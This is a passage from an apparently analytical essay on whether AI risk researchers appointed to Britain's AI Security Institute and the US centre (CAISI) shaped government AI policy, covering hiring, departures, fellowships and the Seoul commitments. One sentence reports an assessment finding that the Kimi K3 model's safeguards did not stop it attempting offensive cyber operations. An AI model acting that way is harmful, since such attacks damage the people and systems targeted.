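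Bengio is the hardest case under the strict rule. In May 2023 he, Christiano, Leung and others published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper on testing models for dangerous abilities. But he had already spent decades on other parts of machine learning, so a rule requiring people to have worked mainly on catastrophic risk would exclude him and reduce the total to four. Hogarth had published a newspaper essay in April 2023 warning about a race to "God-like AI", and counting essays as research would raise the strict total to six.

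The loose rule for counting appointees has no obvious limit. If later jobs count, Kelly qualifies because of her job at Anthropic. Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, mentioned that effective altruism had spread at Stanford, so a determined critic could add Reich, who taught there.

The same article said that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. The table supports the narrower claim that AI risk researchers held two of the UK institute's three top scientific posts, chief technology officer and chief scientist. But the institute's four directors were two career civil servants, an intelligence official and a former political adviser. Of the eight people in the table who ran either the institute or the US centre, only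 Burns, who held his post for four days, meets the strict rule.

### Staff below the top

The Civil Service Commission, which regulates hiring in Britain's civil service, publishes the names of some less senior appointees. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people whom the UK institute reported hiring between April and October 2025. Seven have "engineer" or "engineering" in their job titles. The others include a chief information security officer and a programme manager. Only one title, Head of Alignment, refers directly to a problem associated with catastrophic risk, that of making models pursue the aims their developers intend.

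Job titles are a poor guide to who is an AI risk researcher, though. The title does fit the head of alignment, Benjamin Hilton, who had written a guide to preventing an AI-related catastrophe for 80,000 Hours. But the "Societal Resilience Data Scientist" is Shahar Avin, who came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and was another author of the May 2023 paper. Biographies show that at least two of the 15 are AI risk researchers, one more than a count by title would find. The Commission does not list previous employers, so checking the rest means searching for each person separately.

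Most junior staff cannot be checked even that way. The science department withheld the names of appointees below the senior civil service in *Response*, its reply to a freedom-of-information request, and gave only generic titles, such as "Technical Staff (AI Safety Institute)". The 15 named hires are at most about 15% of the institute's technical staff, who number 100 or more. The institute had around 250 staff in total according to *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an AI Safety Institute job advert from before the name change, which described experienced civil servants working alongside researchers who would normally be at frontier companies.

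### How the UK institute hires

British law normally requires the civil service to fill jobs through fair and open competition, but it lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions. The Commission's *Exceptions* sets out ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. In January 2026 the Commission described in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* how it had adapted these rules for the institute.

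The institute approached the Commission in 2024 because the specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. They tried "class approvals", in which the Commission approved a type of role in advance and set conditions, including technical and behavioural interviews. The institute could then hire a small number of people who met those conditions. The institute reported back, and the Commission raised the limit once it had confidence in the process. The institute can also hire technical staff of almost any nationality, according to the AI Security Institute careers page, while other applicants must meet the usual civil service rules.

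This is fairly strong evidence of expertise supply. The department told the Commission that it had an urgent goal and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government. It did not ask for people with a particular view of the danger. DSIT's *Response*, another reply about appointments, gave the same justification for the institute's short-term hires. But the department had an obvious reason to describe the problem this way, because a shortage of skills is the sort of argument the Commission accepts.

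The evidence on pay complicates this explanation. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* offered £85,000 to £135,000 a year and its *Director AISI* offered £100,000 to £162,500, so a well-paid scientist could earn more than a new director. A more senior post, overseeing the institute and the rest of the department's AI work, was advertised with about 500 staff and a salary of £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. These salaries are high for the British civil service but lower than in the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted. The institute has since advertised for a pay specialist to help it recruit and keep what the AISI notice calls "globally scarce talent".

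People who accept a large pay cut usually have another reason to want the job, such as interesting work, early access to unreleased models, or fear of what those models could do. Low pay may therefore fill a testing body with worried specialists even if the government has no preference for them. The scientist's advert would have the same effect, since it listed loss of control over AI among the risks the institute assesses. The idea of including it could have come from ministers, who had talked about loss of control since 2023, or from AI risk researchers, who held senior posts at the institute by the time of the advert.

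The hiring rules may be a small example of lasting influence. Leung said that "we devised a process" for competing for specialists, with guidance from the Commission, which has since extended the approach to other organisations. If nobody else would have pressed for it, an AI risk researcher helped to change how Britain's civil service recruits, although this is not influence over AI policy.

All 15 named hires had approval for 24 months. Their posts will start to run out in 2027 unless the Commission agrees to extensions, so anyone tracking departures that year will need to separate expired contracts from resignations over policy.

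### The count that caused the argument

The best-known count comes from Politico, which used documents, interviews and staff biographies to report that Open Philanthropy was funding "more than a dozen" AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people working in Congress or the executive branch.

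Three senators were leading on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Including two committees, the article identified six congressional hosts. Their replies reduce the number of fellows who were clearly working on AI rules:

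| Host | What the office said about its fellow |
|---|---|
| Senator Martin Heinrich | Worked under senior aides; the senator decided policy |
| Senator Mike Rounds | No reply |
| Senator Todd Young | Worked on biosecurity, with "limited involvement" in AI policy |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing |
| House Science Committee | Worked on the committee's AI priorities, under policy staff |
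| Senate Commerce Committee | Worked mostly on a semiconductor and research law; later joined the staff |

Offices do not like to suggest that an outsider paid by a foundation is writing their bills, so these answers may understate what the fellows did. Still, two of the six apparently spent most of their time on something else. Other writers repeated Politico's finding in stronger terms. Lazzaro (2023), in a *Fortune* newsletter that month, described the fellows as "directly influencing AI policy". Politico had shown that fellows were present and described them as involved in negotiations, but it did not identify any provision that a fellow had changed.

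Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. But Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

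The programme could attract applicants worried about AI risk without screening for them. An effective altruism website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "AI safety & policy". Horizon also recruits more widely, and a notice at Rutgers University in New Jersey invites applications for 2027 from people with an interest in emerging technology and no policy experience. Horizon has also added a career accelerator, which offers up to $100,000 per participant in career development funding, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

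Ethics specialists objected to the funding regardless of what the fellows believed. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that other organisations, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional technology fellows. However, Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the Association. A count that included indirect funding could therefore place fellows from those older programmes in the same network as Horizon's.

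Horizon's funding has become harder to trace. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Good Ventures, another Moskovitz and Tuna foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists 2024 grants that include $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor recommends grants but the fund's name appears in the tax filing. The filing alone doesn't show whether the money came from people who worry about AI.

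### What to divide by

A total means little without a comparison group. Leung, Irving, Hilton and Avin all meet the strict rule and all worked for the UK institute in 2025. They make up at most 4% of its technical staff, less than 2% of its total staff and less than 1% of the wider AI group. The true shares of AI risk researchers are probably higher, because most of the staff are unnamed. But two of the four held top scientific posts, and AI risk researchers held a majority of those posts.

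Horizon's numbers vary in the same way. The Washington Examiner counted placements in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, less than 3% of the offices of the 535 voting members of Congress. But in 2023 all three of Schumer's lead senators on AI had a fellow. If ten of the 100 senators had one at the time, which is a generous assumption, and chance alone had decided which ten, the probability that they would include those three would have been about 1 in 1,350. That is good evidence of concentration, but it does not show that anyone planned it, since senators writing AI bills want staff who understand AI, and fellows who care about AI want to work for them.

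Showing that a government favoured AI risk researchers would also require knowing who else could have had the jobs. Suppose a testing body hires 20 people and eight are AI risk researchers. If 40 of 100 qualified applicants were AI risk researchers, the body hired them in proportion to their share of applicants. If only 10 were, it hired four times as many as a proportional share. The Commission's list names the people the institute hired, but there is no matching list of those it turned down.

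Counts of other groups would help as well. Burns, Christiano, Irving and Leung, the four people who meet all three rules, had all worked at OpenAI. Their appointments could therefore support a claim that one company's former staff had captured the field, or just that governments hired people who had worked with frontier models. The table also includes an intelligence official, two investors, several career officials and two people from ethics or human rights. Someone could make a similar case for the influence of any of these groups by counting its members.

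Even a complete count of appointees would not show what they changed. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators later added the bill to their version of the annual defence act. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, and Banks's office did not answer. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk favour controls on chip exports, but security hawks with no interest in AI catastrophe also want to keep advanced chips from China. The fellow might have proposed the bill, corrected its technical language or had nothing to do with it, and a count would include one placement in each case.

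## The United States: what changed when appointees left

If a policy depends on one appointee, it should weaken once that person leaves, so departures look like a natural test of influence. The US centre lost three directors between February 2025 and July 2026.

The test is more informative when a programme ends than when it survives. If a testing programme stops a month after its head resigns, and nothing else has changed, the head probably mattered but the influence did not last. If the programme continues, the head may have built something durable, or the programme may never have needed that particular head. Survival is therefore mainly evidence against the view that the head's influence lasted only as long as the appointment.

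Only two of the centre's known leaders, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns, had worked mainly on catastrophic risk. Christiano kept a government post through the change of president, and Burns held his for four days. So the centre has never lost a director who was an AI risk researcher and had served long enough to change much.

### The dispute over Christiano's appointment

Christiano was the best-known AI risk researcher on the team the Commerce Department announced in April 2024. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose model-testing project became METR, an independent evaluation group.

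In March 2024, before the announcement, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST scientists and other staff had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. One source alleged that the agency had rushed him through hiring and that nobody had known about it until that day. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, reportedly chose him herself.

The staff reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, a view that gives priority to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. NIST's reputation rests on careful measurement, and there was no accepted way to measure the chance that a future model would escape human control. Critics of effective altruism also made the familiar objection that focusing on extinction draws attention away from present harms.

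NIST was already suspected of favouritism. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee had criticised it for not announcing a competition for the new institute's research grants. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with ties to effective altruism. A fast and quiet hire would have looked like further favouritism to anyone who thought the movement was getting special treatment.

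Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended Christiano's appointment in the same article. President Biden's executive order had required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for this work. He added on social media that NIST had to hire quickly to meet the order's tight deadlines. But he sympathised with NIST's scientists, since testing for hypothetical risks was new to the agency. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it was going to drive out the agency's best scientists.

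The evidence for a staff revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST, though they may have worked there and hidden it to protect themselves. VentureBeat also did not say how many staff had threatened to leave, so it could have been two or fifty. It is reasonable to believe that some people at NIST disliked the appointment, but not that the agency as a whole opposed it.

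Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment. In Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024), Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, called him "precisely the caliber of expert we need now".

This episode gives some support to each reading of the appointment. Raimondo's personal involvement suggests access through a patron. The staff's objections, if they were widespread, suggest that Christiano's views differed from the department's, as one would expect of someone who might change its position. The job itself looks more like expertise supply. NIST said he would design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on "capabilities of national security concern", an aim Biden's order had set before he arrived.

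### Where the 2024 leaders went

Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, left in early February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. Insurance Journal credited Kelly's year in charge with agreements that let the centre test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, and with cooperation with similar bodies abroad. Kelly said in a parting statement that the centre's future was bright. Anthropic, which had signed one of the testing agreements, later hired Kelly, giving critics of the "revolving door" between government and industry an obvious example.

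Kelly had been a White House economic adviser, so her departure cannot show what happens when an AI risk researcher leaves. The same is true of most of the team. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had spent a long career at NIST and later moved to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Rob Reich, the senior adviser, was on leave from Stanford and returned there. Exit dates for Mara Campbell, Adam Russell and Mark Latonero are harder to establish.

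Christiano did not leave with Kelly, although the same administration had appointed them both. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board. It described his government experience as "spanning two administrations" and referred to him in the present tense as a senior technical adviser at the centre.

Other accounts from 2026 differ about his job. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still called him head of AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* said he had "served" as a senior adviser. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* said in one sentence that he had left the centre and that he still advised a government safety office under the Commerce Department, presumably the same centre.

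Christiano's own website lists him as a technical adviser at the centre and its former technical lead, so he gave up the leading role and stayed on as an adviser. The date of the change is uncertain, but two versions of his biography at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, may indicate the order of events. MATS's *Paul Christiano* describes him as an adviser to the centre who "previously ran" the Alignment Research Center. The other describes him as the executive director of that nonprofit and an adviser to the centre. If the second is newer, he became an adviser first and went back to running the nonprofit later. There is no public sign that he gave up the advisory post between September and early December 2026.

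His duties shrank much more than his title suggests. According to a note to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Testing models is the centre's main work and was the core of the job he took in 2024. He could still advise on standards or ways to reduce risk, but a list of appointees would include him without showing that he had withdrawn from the work that made his appointment important. For a before-and-after test, the date of his recusal is therefore a better departure date than the day he gives up the title.

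Christiano had dealt with some possible conflicts of interest earlier. Financial News reported that he left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, when he joined the government in 2024. In a discussion below Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he wrote that he held no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST or at the time of writing.

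Critics cited the board appointment as another case of AI companies recruiting officials to influence regulation. It may be, but companies also recruit officials who are not known for warning about catastrophe, such as Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in July 2026. These moves are evidence that companies value government experience, but weak evidence of which ideas had been influential in government.

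Christiano's long stay is more useful evidence. If he had depended on Raimondo's patronage, he would probably have left or lost his post when she did, in January 2025. He was still advising the centre about 20 months later, under a commerce secretary who had criticised the old institute's approach. VentureBeat had described his post as non-political, which may partly explain why he stayed, since a change of president does not automatically remove people in such posts. Even so, officials had plenty of time to remove him if they wanted to. "Temporary access" therefore describes his case poorly, but it remains unclear whether he changed the government's aims or only did work that it valued.

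### Two directors in four months

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose another AI risk researcher, Burns, to run the centre. He had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

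Accounts of what happened next conflict. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) excerpted a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources who described private conversations. They said Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic.

The Commerce Department gave a different account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. An earlier version of the article said that Burns would leave the centre, which implies he had already joined it.

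The two accounts are closer on the dates than they look, since someone in the first week of a job could be both at work and "onboarding". They differ more on who made the decision and why. The department gave no reason, while the Post's sources gave one that fits the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, also relayed the Post's claim that Burns had to leave after the White House realised where he had worked. The department could hardly have missed this, since his past employers were the main reason to consider him for the job.

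According to the Post, the Commerce Department wanted Burns, an AI risk researcher, in charge 15 months after Trump took office, but the White House overruled it because of a former employer of his. The Post's account does not suggest that anyone objected to his views on catastrophic risk. His selection is weak evidence that demand for such researchers had survived the change of government. But his removal over a political dispute he had nothing to do with shows that this demand gave them little protection.

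Fall had a different background. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* describes a career in science management, including the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Transformer's sources said in July that the centre under Fall was continuing the research and model testing it had done since the Biden years, which suggests that this work did not depend on having a director who worried about catastrophe.

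Fall resigned on 20 July 2026, three months after taking over. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quoted a Commerce official as saying that the appointment had always been temporary. The department's April statement had not mentioned this, and had called him the "next Director" and praised the leadership he would bring. The department said it expected to name a successor within weeks, and in the meantime gave the job to Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier. In October, CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, announced that Fall had joined it as a vice president.

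In November, according to ABC News, Raman was still running the centre alongside all of NIST.

### The order to stop publishing

The biggest known setback to the centre's work came while Fall was in charge. In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal first reported the instruction and described it as a pause while the administration put Trump's new executive order on AI into effect. The centre was to keep testing models and sharing its results with other agencies.

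The executive order assigned part of the work to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who were to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought the order gave a new group a job the centre already did.

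Republicans as well as Democrats objected. In a letter of 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued that open results helped other researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He also valued the centre's published work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, because it helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, not to anyone at the centre or the Commerce Department.

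Reuters reported a claim that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before October 2026. That would have been around April, the month in which the department chose and dropped Burns. Any later director would have shared control with these two White House officials, so the director's own views on risk would have mattered less.

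The halt was only partial. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, cited a joint American and British assessment that had appeared on NIST's website in July. It found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under Trump's own AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study these and publish the results where appropriate, so the president's written policy did not protect the work either.

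The Commerce Department had already become less open in May. It announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI and then, without explanation, deleted the web page describing them, though the deletion does not show that the agreements ended. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that several federal officials had doubts about giving the government early access to models, because foreign spies could then target it.

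As the centre grew closer to the White House, ABC News reported, critics worried that officials might change or play down its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought it might gain prominence, and perhaps money. Both could be right, because advisers who move closer to a decision-maker often get a better hearing on condition that they say less in public. The loss of publication makes appointees' influence much harder to judge from outside, since the centre's staff could persuade the White House to delay a dangerous model and there might be no public trace of it.

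### What survived

| Feature | Under the 2024 team | By late 2026 | Survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Started | Continuing | Yes |
| Company agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Both still cooperating in July; agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI announced in May, then the page deleted | Yes, as far as is known |
| Technical staff | Small team, with Christiano leading on safety | Small team after several departures; Christiano an adviser with recusals | Partly |
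| Cooperation with Britain | Agreement to share research and testing | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July | Yes |
| Basic budget | Up to $10 million to set up the institute | $10 million a year | Yes |
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | CAISSI, after two changes | No |
| Publication of model tests | Some results published | Mostly halted since June | No |
| Permanent director | Kelly, for a year | None since July | No |
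| Founding executive order | Biden's order in force | Revoked in January 2025 | No |

The work that survived is mostly technical, unlike the mostly political or public work that ended. Expertise supply predicts this pattern quite well. The centre also continued the methodological work NIST is known for. NIST lists the centre's output as including papers on the statistics of testing language models and on monitoring AI systems after release, along with an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. These papers are mild evidence against any fear among staff in 2024 that Christiano would turn a measurement agency into a campaign against human extinction.

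The table leaves out how far the government acted on the centre's findings, which matters more for influence than anything it includes. In the best-documented case, in 2026, the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two powerful Anthropic models, over security fears. According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders, and the centre's tests seem to have had little effect on it.

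Transformer also compared the companies' own safety documents. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the publication may want a stronger centre. That would give it a motive to stress the centre's weakness, but probably not to invent it. The companies' documents are easy to check.

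### The change of president

Comparing the centre before and after Kelly left is almost useless for measuring the influence of Kelly or anyone else on the 2024 team. Within about five months, the country had a new president and a new commerce secretary, the founding order had been revoked, and the centre had a new name and a mission that emphasised innovation. Any of these changes could have altered the centre's work even if the whole 2024 team had stayed.

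Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and Kelly, the centre's director, left about two weeks later. If the centre had already lost its political support, that loss may have caused Kelly's departure, and a simple before-and-after comparison would get cause and effect the wrong way round.

Departures under a single president are a better test, and there were two in 2026. Burns was removed in April, shortly before the web page was deleted and publication was halted. This is weak evidence that AI risk researchers had influence, because Burns may not have been able to prevent either event had he stayed. He might have tried, and a director with his reputation could have made trouble by resigning in protest. But Cairncross and Kratsios had apparently gained a share of control by then, and the White House had just shown that it could remove a director in a week. Fall's departure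 in July is even weaker evidence, because the halt came first.

One could also compare the centre with other offices that existed when the presidency changed. If Trump's administration closed most of the offices that Biden's AI order created but kept this one, its survival would need an explanation specific to the centre, possibly its staff. If most of the technical offices survived, the centre's survival would be unremarkable. The offices also differed in how closely their work related to national security, which could affect the comparison.

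### Did security concerns keep the centre alive?

Perhaps the centre survived because officials came to see powerful models as a security problem and would have kept some testing body whoever had staffed it. When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he attacked the use of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but also promised that the centre would ensure commercial AI met national security standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the renamed body "Pro-Innovation" and "Pro-Science" in its title. Protecting the country from dangerous or foreign models was one of the few parts of the old mission that the new administration could comfortably accept. Budd's letter, a year later, defended the centre almost entirely on grounds of security and competition with China.

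Mythos strengthened the case. In May 2026, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) said the administration's hands-off policy was breaking down as models grew more powerful. The White House was moving to reconcile with Anthropic because its best models were too capable to ignore. If security worries could soften a feud that had led to Burns losing his job about a week earlier, they could easily preserve a small testing office.

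The timing only partly fits this explanation, though. Lutnick decided to keep the centre in June 2025, nearly a year before Mythos caused alarm, so fear of that model cannot have been the original reason, although earlier worries about China may have been. When fear of advanced models peaked in June 2026, the administration gave the classified work to the NSA and other agencies and told the centre to keep quiet, rather than giving it more power. Security concerns therefore explain why Washington kept testing models better than they explain why this office kept doing the testing.

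The 2024 team may account for some of the difference. By the time Trump took office, the centre had working relationships with the two companies whose models mattered most, and staff who knew how to test those models. Transformer described its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington. An administration that wanted tests quickly would have found it easier to keep such an office than to build another. On this view, the appointees had made themselves useful by the time the new government came to care about dangerous models, though they did not persuade it to care. Their work counts as supplying expertise if other specialists could have built the same office, and is closer to lasting influence if few others could have won the companies' cooperation.

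The companies had their own reasons to help. In June 2026 OpenAI called for the government to strengthen the centre, and ABC News later reported that the company had asked for more money and support for it. For companies, voluntary testing by a federal body familiar with the industry is an attractive alternative to compulsory rules. Their support gave the centre a third source of protection, unrelated to the appointees' ideas and only partly related to security.

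On the public evidence, security concerns best explain why testing survived, and the appointees probably helped to keep it at the centre. The appointees would deserve much more credit if, for example, a record from early 2025 showed that Lutnick's staff had proposed closing the institute and that Christiano or a colleague had talked them out of it.

The institute's funding suggests that none of these protectors was very strong. In March 2024, when Christiano's appointment was causing the reported trouble at NIST, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced up to $10 million to establish the institute. In 2026 its annual allocation was still $10 million. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised the total for 2026 to about $15 million. Some lawmakers wanted to authorise closer to $100 million, but a House spending limit prevented this, and the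 bill to put the centre into law would authorise only $20 million.

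## The United Kingdom: tracing advice into decisions

In Britain, unlike in Washington, researchers and officials who advised on AI stayed in government through changes of prime minister, and one of them has published an account of the work. This makes it possible to study some individual decisions by process tracing, a method in which political scientists list each step that must have happened if an adviser's view led to a government act, then look for dated evidence of every step.

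| Step | What would document it |
|---|---|
| The adviser held the view before the government did | Papers or talks from before the appointment |
| The adviser put it to someone who could act on it | A memo, minutes or a dated letter |
| That person changed position | Drafts from before and after |
| The change survived objections from other departments, companies and allies | Comments on drafts, committee minutes |
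| The government acted | A law, a budget or a published text |

A story of this kind is less likely to be true than any one of its steps. If each of the five steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story is about 33% likely (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). People who tell such stories usually have good evidence for the beginning and the end, which are public, but they assume the steps in between.

Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) classifies evidence by how much it can settle. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain possible. For example, an adviser who started work after ministers had agreed a text did not write it, but starting in time proves little, since many other people did too. "Smoking-gun" evidence, such as an email in which a minister accepts an adviser's sentence, would come close to proving influence, but its absence means little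 because governments keep such emails private. British departments can refuse freedom-of-information requests for material on how they formed a policy, and most government records reach the National Archives only after 20 years, which means about 2044 for a decision made in 2024. Most of the tests available now are therefore hoop tests.

### Who advised, and when

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce, with an emphasis on helping the country build and adopt the technology. The next month, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the UK institute to that meeting, where Sunak recalled the three saying that the pace of development surprised even them. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor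 who had published a warning about AI that spring, to chair the taskforce, and described the taskforce's job as mainly safety research.

The meeting came before Hogarth's advice as chair, so that advice fails the hoop test as the original cause of Sunak's interest in safety. The essay could still have contributed. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, from a committee that vets former ministers' new jobs, called Sunak "the driving force" behind the Bletchley summit. Hogarth had more visible influence over later appointments. The taskforce's advisory board included two AI risk researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, along with the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

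Career officials and political advisers have run the institute itself. Oliver Ilott came from the prime minister's office to be its founding director, later became interim head of AI for the whole science department, and now leads the AI Taskforce that Andy Burnham set up in July 2026. Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's chief AI officer, took over as interim director. Henry de Zoete followed in the summer of 2026, and the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) had written to him as director by 7 September. He now shares the title with Nate Burnikell, a civil servant who has worked at the institute since 2023.

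De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser. If his access had depended on Sunak, a Labour government would probably not have given him a bigger job. His return is fairly good evidence that a group of people who took AI risk seriously in 2023 had kept their standing. But he was an entrepreneur and political adviser before that, so his appointment is weaker evidence about AI risk researchers.

Jade Leung is the best test case among those researchers. She had led a governance team at OpenAI and was the institute's chief technology officer when Prime Minister Keir Starmer also made her his AI adviser in August 2025. She reported directly to him and the science secretary and split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Her job was to help Britain benefit from "transformative AI" and prepare for its effects.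 The announcement mentioned economic growth but not catastrophe.

Matt Clifford, an investor and an earlier adviser to the prime minister, has since joined Anthropic. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, objected that Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at the company while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research.

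Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of what the Cabinet Office called personal circumstances, and became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. In the same notice, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres. None of these is a rule for AI companies. But a farewell tribute is a poor record of her work, and a minister was unlikely to praise her for advice the government had rejected.

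Her departure comes close to the natural experiment that Haas recommended, since she left for private reasons while the prime minister stayed. Two months later Burnham gave his strongest warning yet about losing control of AI, which suggests that his attention to the subject didn't depend on her daily presence. But two months is a short time, and she still advises the government. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, has also announced that he is leaving for family reasons and will keep an advisory role. If Burnham stays in office, 2027 will allow a cleaner before-and-after comparison than any of the departures in Washington.

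### The wording of the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, Britain and South Korea hosted a summit at which 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish a plan for handling severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

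In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving writes that he officially started at the institute in April 2024, and that within days colleagues asked for his input on the wording "to ensure all the technical details were right". He passes the hoop test, because he had arrived before the summit and knew the subject. His account also implies that other people had already drafted a text.

The main idea predated Irving's appointment. Anthropic had published a policy with risk thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The government and several of the companies therefore held the view before he could have put it to them. In the role he describes, he supplied expertise by checking the technical language of a promise whose aim was already settled.

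The wording can still matter a lot. The promise covers developing a model as well as deploying it, so a company could break it before releasing anything. Getting the word "develop" into the text against resistance would count as influence on policy, but Irving does not claim to have done so. The drafts from April and May 2024 would show what he changed, but neither government has published them.

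AI risk researchers shaped the commitments by another route. METR, which began as a project that Beth Barnes led within Christiano's Alignment Research Center, promoted this kind of threshold policy to the companies in 2023. Its staff held no British government post at the time. The ideas reached an international text mainly through the companies that signed it, so a count of appointees would miss this influence.

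### Irving as a witness

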